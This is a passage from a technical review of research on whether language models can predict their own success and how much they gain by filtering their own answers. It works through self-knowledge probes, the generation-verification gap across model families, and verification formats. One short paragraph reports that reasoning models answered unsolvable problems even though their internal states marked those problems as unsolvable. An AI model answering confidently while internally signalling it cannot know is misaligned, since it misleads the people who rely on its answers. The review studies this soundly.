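Model B predicted its own success better than model A could, but A had no such advantage in predicting its own success. B may have been a slightly better predictor in general, which would hide A's advantage and inflate B's. If so, the average of the two differences, about 0.013 AUROC, estimates the advantage of predicting oneself. This is probably a low estimate of the self-knowledge each model had before fine-tuning, because a model can also learn from the fine-tuning labels which questions the other model can answer.

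In later experiments, the model-specific part was also modest. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether each of three instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer a question correctly. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. Each probe used either the activations of the model being predicted or another model's activations on the same question. Over full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over the best alternative.

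The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which makes one model a good stand-in for another. Where they differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A natural explanation is that models memorise different facts but tend to find the same mathematics problems hard. The same overall pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model.

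Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the crossed training with larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both models' success on MMLU from the question alone, and the two did about equally well whichever model they were predicting. When the predictors could also see the response, Qwen did better on both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. This suggests that scale could help P(True) more than P(IK), because greater knowledge helps a model check an answer, and in P(IK) it sees only the question.

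Problems that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for humans. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on a model's activations predicted its failures better than those ratings did. This is consistent with the finding that models have no privileged information in mathematics, because another model's activations might have predicted the failures just as well.

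### What pretraining supplies and what fine-tuning adds

Kadavath and colleagues changed the weights of the whole model when they trained P(IK), so the score depends on what the model learned in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Larger models may have done better because pretraining gave them clearer information about what they know, or because they learned more from the same labelled questions. Comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning can't separate these explanations, because the untrained head gives no useful score.

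Probes on a frozen model come closer to measuring the information it already had. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a simple probe on six open models. They averaged each model's activations over trivia questions it answered correctly, did the same for those it answered incorrectly, and drew a line from one average to the other. They then scored each new question by where its activations fell along that line. As few as 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of about 48,500. Because the method learns so little from the labels, it must depend mostly on information already in the model, though for most of these models that information reflects post-training as well as pretraining.

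Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each question that contain nothing about the model being tested. On trivia, these classifiers predicted success better than the probe for five of the six models, so much of a model's success there is predictable from the wording of the question. But when they applied the trivia-trained predictors to three other sets of factual questions and to simple arithmetic, the probe predicted better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The activations evidently contain information that generalizes better than the topic or style of a question.

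None of the probes trained on trivia predicted success on GSM8K well. The best AUROC was 0.601, close to the 0.624 that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had reached. The probes probably failed to transfer from trivia to mathematics, since probes trained on mathematics do much better on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 for three small Qwen models on mathematics tasks. Results for programming are similar. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone.

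### Larger and newer models

Later work gives little support for the idea that larger models predict their own success better, although none of it is a controlled test of pretraining compute. Cencerrado and colleagues' largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.75 over all six test sets, while their other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, ranged from 0.72 to 0.75. The researchers describe the signal as strongest in the largest model, which had the highest AUROC on trivia and on a set of questions about Olympic medals.

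Lugoloobi and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size either. When a Qwen2.5-Math model gave a single answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.79 at 7 billion. When the model took a majority vote over five answers, the AUROC was 0.76 at 1.5 billion and 0.80 at 7 billion.

Extra reasoning when answering made success harder to predict. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from low to high reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76. Pretraining can't explain the change, because the weights were the same in both settings. Predictions from the wording or length of the question also got worse, so the few remaining failures were probably generally harder to predict from the question. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances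 to go wrong or recover after the point the probe measures.

Developers can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for this estimate before each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at telling them apart than weaker ones. More capable Claude models did better than weaker ones, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast.

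The researchers then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and taking away $1 for failure. The model could decline any of them, and the tasks were chosen so that it could solve about half. All the models stayed overconfident even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made more money, although it became no better at telling which ones it could complete. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts of success, so the main problem was that those forecasts were too high.

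On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their success again after every step. The reasoning models forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been replaced by their developers, so the results may not hold for current systems. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) similarly found that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own responses, including whether a question would be difficult for them, and that larger or more capable models were not consistently better at it.

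### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often the models abstained when they should have, although a model that can predict its failures might be expected to decline questions more sensibly. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

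This is only indirect evidence about P(IK), because a question with a missing premise has no answer, while P(IK) concerns questions that have an answer the model may not know. A model may also have information about its chances of answering correctly that doesn't affect whether it abstains. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this for reasoning models, whose internal states distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems even when the models answered both. In contrast, some of the models that Cencerrado and colleagues studied said "I don't know" without being invited to, mostly on the questions where the probe's score was lowest.

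## The log-linear trend across seven families of base models

Song and colleagues directly measured whether larger models get better at picking the right answer from several attempts at one question, which Anthropic's experiments with P(True) and P(IK) don't show clearly. They used seven families of open base models, so a pattern in one family can be checked against the others, while Anthropic had four models of one kind. Their main finding is that the relative GV-gap, the gain from filtering as a share of the room for improvement, grows with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it grows by a fixed amount each time compute increases tenfold.

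### Measuring the gain from filtering

The paper is about self-improvement, in which a model writes many answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it judged best. Song and colleagues measure the effect of the judging step before this training, because training can raise a score for unrelated reasons, such as by teaching the model to end its solutions in the format the grading program expects.

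The running example is rejection sampling, which keeps the answers that score above a threshold and discards the rest. A model is asked how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. The correct answer is $10. The model writes five solutions, of which three reach $10, one reaches $6 and one reaches $8, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct solutions and the $8 one. Two of the three accepted solutions are correct, so filtering raises accuracy to 66.7%, and the GV-gap is 6.7 percentage points.

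For a whole benchmark, let a be the accuracy on one question before filtering and b the accuracy after it. The two measures are

GV-gap = average over questions of (b − a)

relative GV-gap = average over questions of (b − a) / (1 − a)

In the babysitting example there are 40 points left to gain, so the relative GV-gap is 6.7/40, or 16.7%.

The paper's definition is slightly more general. It weights each answer by a function of the verifier's score, and b is the weighted accuracy. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for scores at or above the threshold and 0 below it. A softer choice is e^(s/β), where s is the score and a smaller β gives high scores relatively more weight. This corresponds to a common form of reinforcement learning, but the main experiments use rejection sampling.

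With rejection sampling, the gap on a question depends on only three numbers. These are the accuracy a, the share t of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts. The verifier accepts at + (1 − a)f of all answers, and at of these are correct. Some algebra then gives

GV-gap on one question = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f)

In the example, a is 0.6, t is 2/3 and f is 1/2, so the gap is again 6.7 points. If t and f are equal, the gap is zero, however many answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, filtering lowers accuracy.

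### Why the gain is divided by the room for improvement

Song and colleagues introduce the relative measure with the example of a generator that is already 99% accurate. Even a perfect verifier could raise its accuracy by only one percentage point, so comparing its GV-gap with that of a 50% accurate model would be unfair.

Later work supports their expectation that such a generator's few errors would also be subtle. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the verifier and changed the generator. GPT-4o caught far fewer of the wrong answers from the strongest generators, and filtering helped them less than it helped weak and medium ones. Dividing by the room for improvement corrects for the ceiling on the gain but not for the subtlety of the errors, so a rising relative GV-gap is somewhat more impressive than it first looks.

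But there is also an effect in the other direction. Dividing the formula above by 1 − a gives

relative GV-gap on one question = a(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f)

and this rises with a even if t and f stay the same. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 10% of the time, the GV-gap is 4.3 points and the relative GV-gap is 4.8%. At 50% accuracy the figures are 10.0 points and 20.0%, and at 80% they are 5.7 points and 28.6%. The verifier is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers in all three cases. The relative gain is larger for the more accurate generator because the wrong answers that slip through are a smaller part of what remains.

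So a larger model's relative GV-gap can grow just because it answers more questions correctly. By the same formula, the absolute gap can rise and then fall as models improve, because a(1 − a) is largest at 50% accuracy.

### The experiment

The seven families are Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5. Song and colleagues tested them mainly on 1,320 questions from GSM8K, the school-level word problems that Anthropic also used, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once, making about 169,000 judgments on GSM8K and 640,000 on MATH.

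In the format with the clearest trend, the verifier writes a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10. The researchers call this format CoT-Score, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The results below use this format and keep answers that score at least 8. Other formats give different results, some of them quite erratic.

Solutions are graded only on their final answer, so one that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. But under the prompt's instructions, the verifier should give a 10 only when both the answer and the derivation are right. A verifier that follows this rule strictly could lose a little accuracy by marking down such solutions.

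The verifiers were rarely strict. In the score distributions the paper charts, 10 is the most common score for every model. A filter that lets most answers through can't change accuracy by much, which probably helps explain why even the best GV-gap in this format is under four points.

To save compute, the researchers had each answer judged only once, which adds some noise. To see how much this matters, they had the Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times with a correct-or-incorrect format. The larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most answers, so a single check is a reasonable stand-in for repeated ones in larger models but is less reliable in smaller ones.

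### How the two measures can disagree

The choice of measure matters because the GV-gap and the relative GV-gap can move in opposite directions as models grow. In the Qwen-2 family, accuracy on GSM8K rises from 48.82% at 1.5 billion parameters to 76.42% at 7 billion. The GV-gap falls from 2.78 to 1.97 points, so filtering helps the larger model less, but the relative GV-gap rises from 9.96% to 13.73% because the larger model had much less room to improve.

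The smaller model gets 51.18% of its answers wrong, and its GV-gap of 2.78 percentage points is 5.4% of that error rate. The larger model gets 23.58% wrong, and its gap of 1.97 points is 8.4% of that. Both percentages are well below the relative GV-gaps in the paper, because they divide the overall gap by the overall error rate, while the paper divides on each question and then averages.

Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on an easy question, which is half of the possible gain, and from 10% to 19% on a hard one, which is a tenth of the possible gain. Dividing the average GV-gap (7 points) by the average error (50%) gives 14%, while averaging the two shares gives 30%. The first method gives more weight to hard questions because most of the errors are there, while the second counts every question equally. The second figure is higher whenever filtering recovers a larger share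 of the errors on easy questions, which the formula for a constant verifier predicts it will.

Equal weighting also makes the measure sensitive to questions that a model almost always gets right. Suppose 127 of its 128 answers to a question are correct. If the verifier accepts 99 correct answers and rejects the wrong one, the relative GV-gap on this question is 100%. If it also accepts the wrong one, accuracy drops from 99.2% among all answers to 99.0% among accepted answers, and the relative GV-gap is −28%. On questions that the model always gets right, the formula gives 0/0, so the calculation has to leave them out or count them as zero.

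The GV-gap and the relative GV-gap can differ in sign. With a threshold of 9 instead of 8, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model has a GV-gap of 0.70 points but a relative GV-gap of −0.35%. Small losses on nearly solved questions would produce this combination.

### Does the relative gap rise with compute?

Qwen-1.5 is the best family for testing the trend because it has seven sizes. But its models were not all trained on the same amount of text, so parameter counts alone give the wrong ratios of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists 2.4 trillion training tokens for the three smallest models, 4 trillion for the next three and 3 trillion for the largest. The compute figures in the table come from that paper and use the estimate 6 × parameters × tokens. The fifth column is the GV-gap divided by the overall error.

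| Qwen-1.5 model | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Accuracy on GSM8K | GV-gap (points) | GV-gap / overall error | Relative GV-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.2 | 11.31% | −0.01 | 0.0% | −0.13% |
| 1.8B | 25.9 | 32.81% | 0.95 | 1.4% | 3.10% |
| 4B | 57.6 | 50.21% | 2.14 | 4.3% | 6.92% |
| 7B | 168 | 53.17% | 1.84 | 3.9% | 5.50% |
| 14B | 336 | 63.87% | 1.69 | 4.7% | 8.00% |
| 32B | 768 | 70.25% | 1.84 | 6.2% | 8.40% |
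| 72B | 1,296 | 74.55% | 2.47 | 9.7% | 14.96% |

The relative GV-gap clearly rises, but not at every step. Song and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic, but the 7-billion-parameter model has a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion-parameter one. With a threshold of 9, the gap drops to −0.35% at 7B and also falls slightly from 14B to 32B.

The fifth column follows the same pattern, including the dip at 7B, so the upward trend is not an artefact of averaging question by question.

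Noise could explain the dip. The variation in GV-gap across questions, which the paper reports, implies a standard error of about 0.1 to 0.15 points for these models. If the measurements are treated as independent, the fall from 2.14 to 1.84 is about one and a half standard errors of the difference, while the rise from 1.84 at 32B to 2.47 at 72B is about four. The relative measure is probably noisier, because a single verdict can change it so much.

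The other five families in the GSM8K results each have two to four models. Qwen-2.5 is missing because the researchers tested it only on MATH.

| Family | Sizes | GV-gap (points) | Relative GV-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 0.64, 2.78, 1.97, 2.08 | 1.58%, 9.96%, 13.73%, 14.34% |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 0.25, 0.97, 3.44 | 0.39%, 1.79%, 12.22% |
| Llama-3 | 8B, 70B | 2.10, 2.59 | 6.16%, 13.24% |
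| Llama-3.1 | 8B, 70B | 2.09, 2.71 | 7.02%, 12.65% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B, 34B | 1.88, 3.61, 2.86 | 6.60%, 14.29%, 16.69% |

The entry for the largest Qwen-2 model is probably a misprint, because both of its figures are identical to those for the 7B model at a threshold of 9. Elsewhere in the paper, the largest model's GV-gap is 2.28 points, not 2.08, so its true relative GV-gap may well be higher than 14.34%. At a threshold of 9, the largest model's relative GV-gap is 19.92%.

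The relative GV-gap rises in 14 of the 15 steps from one model size to the next across all six families. This is good evidence that the gap tends to grow with size within a family, at least on GSM8K with this format. As with Anthropic's models, the evidence can't separate size from compute.

For MATH, Song and colleagues plot the relative GV-gap for Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-2, and draw the same conclusion from the graphs.

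### Is the line straight?

The conjecture is more specific than a rising trend. It holds that within one family

relative GV-gap ≈ c + k × log₁₀(pretraining compute)

where c and k are constants for that family. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds k percentage points. The researchers expect k to differ between families. They also limit the conjecture to verification formats that show the scaling trend in the first place, which makes it harder to refute, because a format without a straight line can simply fall outside it.

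An ordinary least-squares line through the seven Qwen-1.5 models shows the relative GV-gap rising by about 5.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 1.1. The slope would be about 6.0 if every model had been trained on the same number of tokens. At 5.3 points, raising the gap from 15% to 30% would take nearly 700 times as much compute.

The line accounts for about 83% of the variation, but almost any steadily rising curve would fit seven data points fairly well. The errors are also sizable. The relative GV-gap rises by only 1.5 points between the 4B and 32B models, where compute grows 13-fold, but by 6.6 points between the 32B and 72B models, where compute grows 1.7-fold.

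A stricter test is to fit the line without the largest model and see whether it predicts that model's result. The line fitted to the six smaller models has a slope of about 4.0 and predicts 10.0% at 72B. The measured value is 15.0%, so the line correctly predicts a gain but badly underestimates its size.

Llama-2 has only three models, but all of them were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the ratios of compute are easy to work out. The fitted slope is about 12.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than twice the slope for Qwen-1.5. The three points do not lie on a line, though, since the slope is 5.2 from 7B to 13B and 14.3 from 13B to 70B.

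Yi-1.5's curve seems to bend the other way. Most of the rise comes between 6B and 9B, where compute grows by only half if the three models were trained on similar amounts of text, and there is little further gain up to 34B. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have only two models each in the table, which is enough to estimate a slope (about 7.5 points per tenfold increase in compute for Llama-3) but not to test whether the trend is log-linear.

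The published numbers are much stronger evidence that the relative GV-gap rises with pretraining compute than that the rise is log-linear. A straight line is a reasonable first description, but each family has only two to seven noisy points, which makes it hard to establish any particular curve.

### How much of the trend could accuracy explain?

The relative GV-gap rises with accuracy even for a verifier that gets no better. Across all 21 models in the GSM8K tables, the correlation between the relative gap and accuracy is 0.90. This figure pools all the families, whereas the compute conjecture requires a separate line for each one.

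A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If a verifier accepts a similar share of the answers to every question, the relative GV-gap is roughly accuracy times a factor that depends on how well the verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones. Dividing the relative GV-gap by accuracy estimates that factor. The estimate is inexact, partly because acceptance rates vary between questions.

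For Qwen-1.5, the factor is about zero at 0.5B, stays between 0.09 and 0.14 with no clear trend from 1.8B to 32B, and is 0.20 at 72B. So between 1.8B and 32B, the relative GV-gap rises about as much as higher accuracy alone would produce. In Qwen-2, the factor increases from 0.06 to 0.20 between the two smallest models, then declines slightly in the larger ones.

In Llama-2, by contrast, the factor rises from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.25. Accuracy can't account for most of that rise, and the larger Llama-2 models do seem to be much better at telling their own correct answers from their wrong ones, so the trend is not entirely an effect of the measure. Verification may also have improved where the factor is flat, because a verifier that keeps the same separation while its generator's mistakes get subtler has improved in absolute terms.

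### Can small models improve themselves at all?

Song and colleagues state, under the heading "Small Models can not Self-improve", that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have zero or negative GV-gaps under nearly all verification methods. They report the same behaviour for Pythia and OPT, two older families of open models. They attribute it to these models lacking the minimum ability to follow instructions and reason that a verifier needs.

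The GSM8K table agrees with the claim for only one of the three named models. It lists eight combinations of format and threshold for each model.

| Model | Positive GV-gaps out of eight | Range (points) | GV-gap with scored reasoning, threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 2 | −3.68 to 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 7 | −6.59 to 4.59 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 | 0.00 to 2.33 | 0.25 |

Most of the positive gaps are below one point, and the larger ones come from a format in which the verifier gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It would be more accurate to claim that these small models gain little from checks that require written reasoning.

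"Small" is also a slightly odd description of Llama-2 7B, because the paper means small in pretraining compute. By the same estimate as before, Llama-2 7B took 84 × 10²¹ FLOPs to pretrain, more than the 58 × 10²¹ for Qwen-1.5 4B, which had a GV-gap of 2.14 points. But Llama-2 7B solved only 11.64% of the GSM8K problems, while Qwen-1.5 4B solved 50.21%. Low ability on the task describes the three named models better than low compute does.

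### Other temperatures and the absolute gap

Sampling temperature affects how varied the answers are, so it could create or hide the trend. Song and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the Qwen-1.5 family at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, using the same temperature for the answers and the judgments. The relative GV-gap again rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. They noted one exception, the 14B model at temperature 1, and attributed it to the extra randomness at that temperature.

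At the original temperature of 0.7, the 7B model was the exception to the ordering. Because the exception moved from one model to another between runs, it looks more like noise than a peculiarity of either model. The gains were smaller at temperature 0.5, which the researchers attributed to less variety among the answers.

The ablation shows that the trend doesn't depend on one sampling temperature. But it uses the same models and questions as before, so it adds little evidence about whether other model families would follow the same line.

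The researchers found no comparable scaling of the absolute GV-gap at any of the three temperatures. In the scored-reasoning results, the largest model in each of the six families still has a higher GV-gap than the smallest, but the gap doesn't rise steadily with size. In Qwen-1.5 it climbs to 2.14 points at 4B, then stays below that level until 72B, and in Yi-1.5 the 9B model has the largest gap. This is roughly the pattern to expect when accuracy passes 50% and the room for improvement starts to shrink.

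The absolute gap is the more relevant measure for deciding whether to filter answers, because it is the number of extra correct answers per hundred. The largest Qwen-1.5 model gains about two and a half correct answers per hundred by judging its own work with this format, and a model with one-eighteenth as many parameters gains about two.

### Related results from 2026

The obvious next test is to fit the same line to newer families of base models, but nobody seems to have published such a fit. Later research has instead studied the gap between generating and verifying in settings where something other than pretraining compute varies.

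*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun et al., 2026) presents a theory of how the gap between a model's solving and verifying abilities drives self-improvement. The theory describes how one model changes over rounds of training on its own output. It does not address how the starting gap differs between small and large pretrained models.

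*The Future of Facts* (2026) tracked how models learned invented facts during fine-tuning. Models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, so a gap between the two abilities opened early in training. The gap usually narrowed as both abilities approached their limits, and it closed faster in larger models. This gap is not a gain from filtering, but it is another case in which more learning first widens a gap and then shrinks it, so a steady rise in the absolute gap with compute shouldn't be the default expectation.

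The experiment closest to Song and colleagues' own is by Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 models on preferences derived from the models' own verdicts, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model went from 31.0% to 40.7%. These gains are about 0.7% and 14% of the possible improvement.

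These models are instruction-tuned, and the researchers measured accuracy after training, so the figures include the effect of the training itself. The figures are not a refit of the relative GV-gap. Qi and colleagues suggest that the benefit grows non-linearly with scale, and that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before the usefulness of its verdicts outweighs their noise.

The GSM8K results fit that suggestion well. All four models with an accuracy below 30% have a relative GV-gap under 2%, and all the models above 45% have a gap of at least 5.5%. Only Qwen-1.5 1.8B falls between these groups, with an accuracy of 32.81% and a relative GV-gap of 3.10%. The match at 30% is probably a coincidence, since the tasks and measures differ. Still, a gain that stays near zero until a model is reasonably competent would explain the flat start in Llama-2 better than a straight line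 does.

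## How the format of the check changes the trend

The steady rise in the relative GV-gap appears when the model checks an answer by writing a short justification and then a score out of ten. Song and colleagues tested the same base models with three other formats on GSM8K. Asking for a yes/no verdict after written reasoning gives a similar trend. The other two formats, which use the probability of the word "Correct" or compare answers in pairs, produce large reversals in some model families.

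### Four ways of asking for a verdict

Suppose a model is asked for the total price of two teas at $3 each and a cake at $5, and it answers $13 instead of $11. The table gives an invented prompt for each format.

| Format | Invented prompt | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Is the solution Correct or Incorrect? Judgement:" | Answers with a high probability of "Correct" as the next word |
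| Yes/no | "Check the solution, explain briefly, and end with 'correct' or 'incorrect'." | Answers that the model calls correct |
| Score | "Check the solution, explain briefly, and end with a mark from 1 to 10." | Answers with a mark of at least 8 |
| Tournament | "Solution A gives $13 and solution B gives $11. Explain briefly which is better, and end with A or B." | The one answer in 32 that wins five rounds |

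The probability format is almost the same as Anthropic's P(True), since the model has to give its verdict immediately. The yes/no and score formats let it redo the calculation first. In a tournament, the model only has to decide which of two answers is better, not whether either is right, and each round halves the number of answers left.

### The same models under each format

The next table shows the relative GV-gap (in percent) of the four largest Qwen-1.5 models, with the plain GV-gap in percentage points in brackets. The probability format here keeps about the top fifth of the answers to each question, which the paper labels "top 0.8".

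| Format | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15.84 (7.42) | −15.54 (−5.61) | −6.67 (−1.98) | 18.65 (4.75) |
| Yes/no | 14.06 (4.07) | 7.77 (1.79) | 15.31 (3.07) | 21.82 (3.55) |
| Score | 5.50 (1.84) | 8.00 (1.69) | 8.40 (1.84) | 14.96 (2.47) |
| Tournament | 10.26 (3.59) | 12.19 (3.16) | −4.55 (−1.03) | 32.06 (6.40) |

With the probability format, choosing an answer at random would work better than relying on the 14B model's check of its own answers. With the other three formats, filtering improves the same model's results.

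The relative figures for the probability format are not quite comparable with the rest, because only they equal the GV-gap divided by the overall error rate (7.42/46.83 is 15.84%). The yes/no figures would be 8.7%, 5.0%, 10.3% and 13.9% if calculated that way. The reversals don't depend on which calculation is used, because the plain GV-gaps also change sign.

Across the six families in the GSM8K results, the relative gap rises in 14 of the 15 steps from one model size to the next under the yes/no format, the same count as under the score format. It rises in 13 steps under the probability format and 10 under the tournament. The count for the probability format is surprisingly high, given the table above. Under that format, the gap falls only in the collapse at Qwen-1.5 14B and between the two largest Qwen-2 models, where it drops from 19.74% to 13.00%. It rises at every step in the Llama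 and Yi families.

From 8 to 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1's relative gap rises from 8.77% to 22.47% under the probability format but falls from 14.97% to −1.03% in the tournament. Whether the gap grows or shrinks therefore seems to depend on the particular combination of model and format, which makes it hard to predict from model size.

Chance affects the tournament more because so few answers survive it. A rough calculation puts the standard error of its GV-gap between half a point and one point, depending on how many tournaments each question had. The true gaps at Qwen-1.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, measured at −1.03 and −0.40 points, could therefore be zero. But the next smaller models gained 3.16 and 4.78 points, and chance is unlikely to explain differences that large.

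A preference for whichever answer comes first is not a good explanation either. Song and colleagues found that models chose the first answer with an average probability of 0.56 (standard deviation 0.12). If the order is unrelated to correctness, such a preference adds noise and moves the gain towards zero, but it doesn't make models choose wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Cut-offs and crowded scores

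A filter can keep a fixed share of the answers to each question or keep every answer above a fixed score. Keeping the top fifth depends only on how the model ranks the answers, so recalibrating the scores without changing the ranking would not help the 14B model. Its highest-scoring answers are wrong more often than its answers overall.

The model's other results suggest that its scores still contain some useful information. With a fixed cut-off at a probability of 0.7, the GV-gap is +2.36 points, but at 0.8 it is −1.06. The gap also falls when a filter based on rank becomes stricter, from −2.04 points when it keeps about the top 30% to −5.61 when it keeps the top 20%. One explanation is that low probabilities identify wrong answers fairly well, but wrong answers receive the very highest probabilities too often, so a mild filter helps and a strict one hurts.

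For most models, the gain from the probability and tournament formats rises and then falls as the filter gets stricter. In a tournament, each extra round usually adds less than the last, because the wrong answers that remain are the ones the verifier tends to pick. Under the score format, a higher cut-off generally gives a larger gain. The yes/no format has only two possible scores, so moving the cut-off between them has no effect.

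The best cut-off was similar for most models, so Song and colleagues suggest finding it with a small model and using it for a large one, though they don't expect it to work for other tasks. They reported their results at the best-performing cut-offs, so someone who had to choose one without seeing the correct answers would probably gain slightly less.

The score format has ten levels, but the models tend to give their own answers a 10, which the researchers describe as an expected bias towards those answers. The choice of cut-off therefore has little effect. Raising it from 8 to 9 changes the GV-gap of Llama-2 70B only from 3.44 to 3.45 points, and no cut-off can separate a right answer from a wrong one if both have a 10.

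### Requiring several checks to agree

Song and colleagues found that the correlations between the formats' scores were generally low, which suggests that the formats don't all measure the same judgment. The correlations were highest between versions of the probability format and between the two formats in which the model marks one answer after written reasoning.

Written reasoning improves accuracy slightly on most questions, while the probability format pushes accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%. This may be why the probability format stops being useful quickly in repeated self-training. After one round of training on answers selected with the probability format, the 7B Qwen-1.5 model had almost nothing left to gain from it, while the yes/no format remained useful for two or three rounds.

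Low correlation between checks helps when a filter requires several of them to agree. Suppose half of the answers are right, and each of two checks accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass the first check, 60% are right. If the two checks err independently, 81% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones pass both, so 69% of the answers that pass both are right.

Requiring both a "correct" verdict and a score of at least 8 beat the better of the two checks in 19 of the 21 models. For Llama-2 70B, the GV-gap was 3.73 points with the yes/no check, 3.44 with the score and 5.79 with both. Fully independent checks would have gained roughly the sum of the two separate gains, about 7.2 points, so the checks must share some of their mistakes.

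Adding a harmful check can undo the benefit of the others. Qwen-1.5 14B gained 2.45 points with the two reasoned checks together, but lost 5.60 points when the filter also required a high probability of "Correct". Llama-3.1 8B gained less with all three checks (2.96 points) than with the probability format alone (4.34 points), although each check helped on its own. Requiring the two reasoned checks to agree doesn't remove the dip at Qwen-1.5 14B, where the gain is about half the gain at 7B.

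It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from using different formats, because running one check twice and requiring the verdicts to agree would also reduce noise. Song and colleagues left repeated checks of the same kind to future work.

### Anthropic's changes to the prompt

Anthropic's experiments separate the effects on calibration and discrimination more clearly. The standard BIG Bench format requires a model to write out its chosen option in full. Kadavath and colleagues improved calibration by labelling the options so that the model had to give only a letter. Giving the model five solved examples instead of none improved calibration further.

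Including "none of the above" as an option hurt both accuracy and calibration, apparently because even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against picking it. Showing the model five or even twenty solved examples did not remove the bias. This is odd, because the same model was well calibrated on most True/False questions about single answers. If it can reject three options one at a time, it has the information it needs to choose "none of the above", but it apparently does not combine those judgments.

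The main comparison for P(True) is between a fixed prompt and a prompt with twenty solved examples from the task. The paper calls the fixed prompt "zero-shot", but it contains six solved examples that resemble trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank questions. It was the first prompt the researchers tried, and they didn't optimize it. Using more examples from the task improved calibration much more than AUROC. That makes sense if the examples mostly show the model how often answers to this kind of question are right.

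Using more examples from the task did not improve every result. On GSM8K and HumanEval, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 seemed to be more accurate under the fixed prompt, possibly because answers to these tasks are long.

Showing the model five of its own samples before it judges one of them gives it new information. If the samples for the third US president include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, they show which answer the model gives most often. This improved performance significantly on trivia, arithmetic and Lambada, but less on programs and worked solutions, probably because agreement between long answers is harder to spot.

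The reported Brier scores don't show whether this improvement was in calibration or discrimination. The samples probably help discrimination more than extra solved examples do, because they can change the order in which the model ranks answers. But some of that help may only separate hard questions from easy ones. If five samples all give different answers, the question is probably hard, and the model can lower P(True) for all of them without knowing which one is right.

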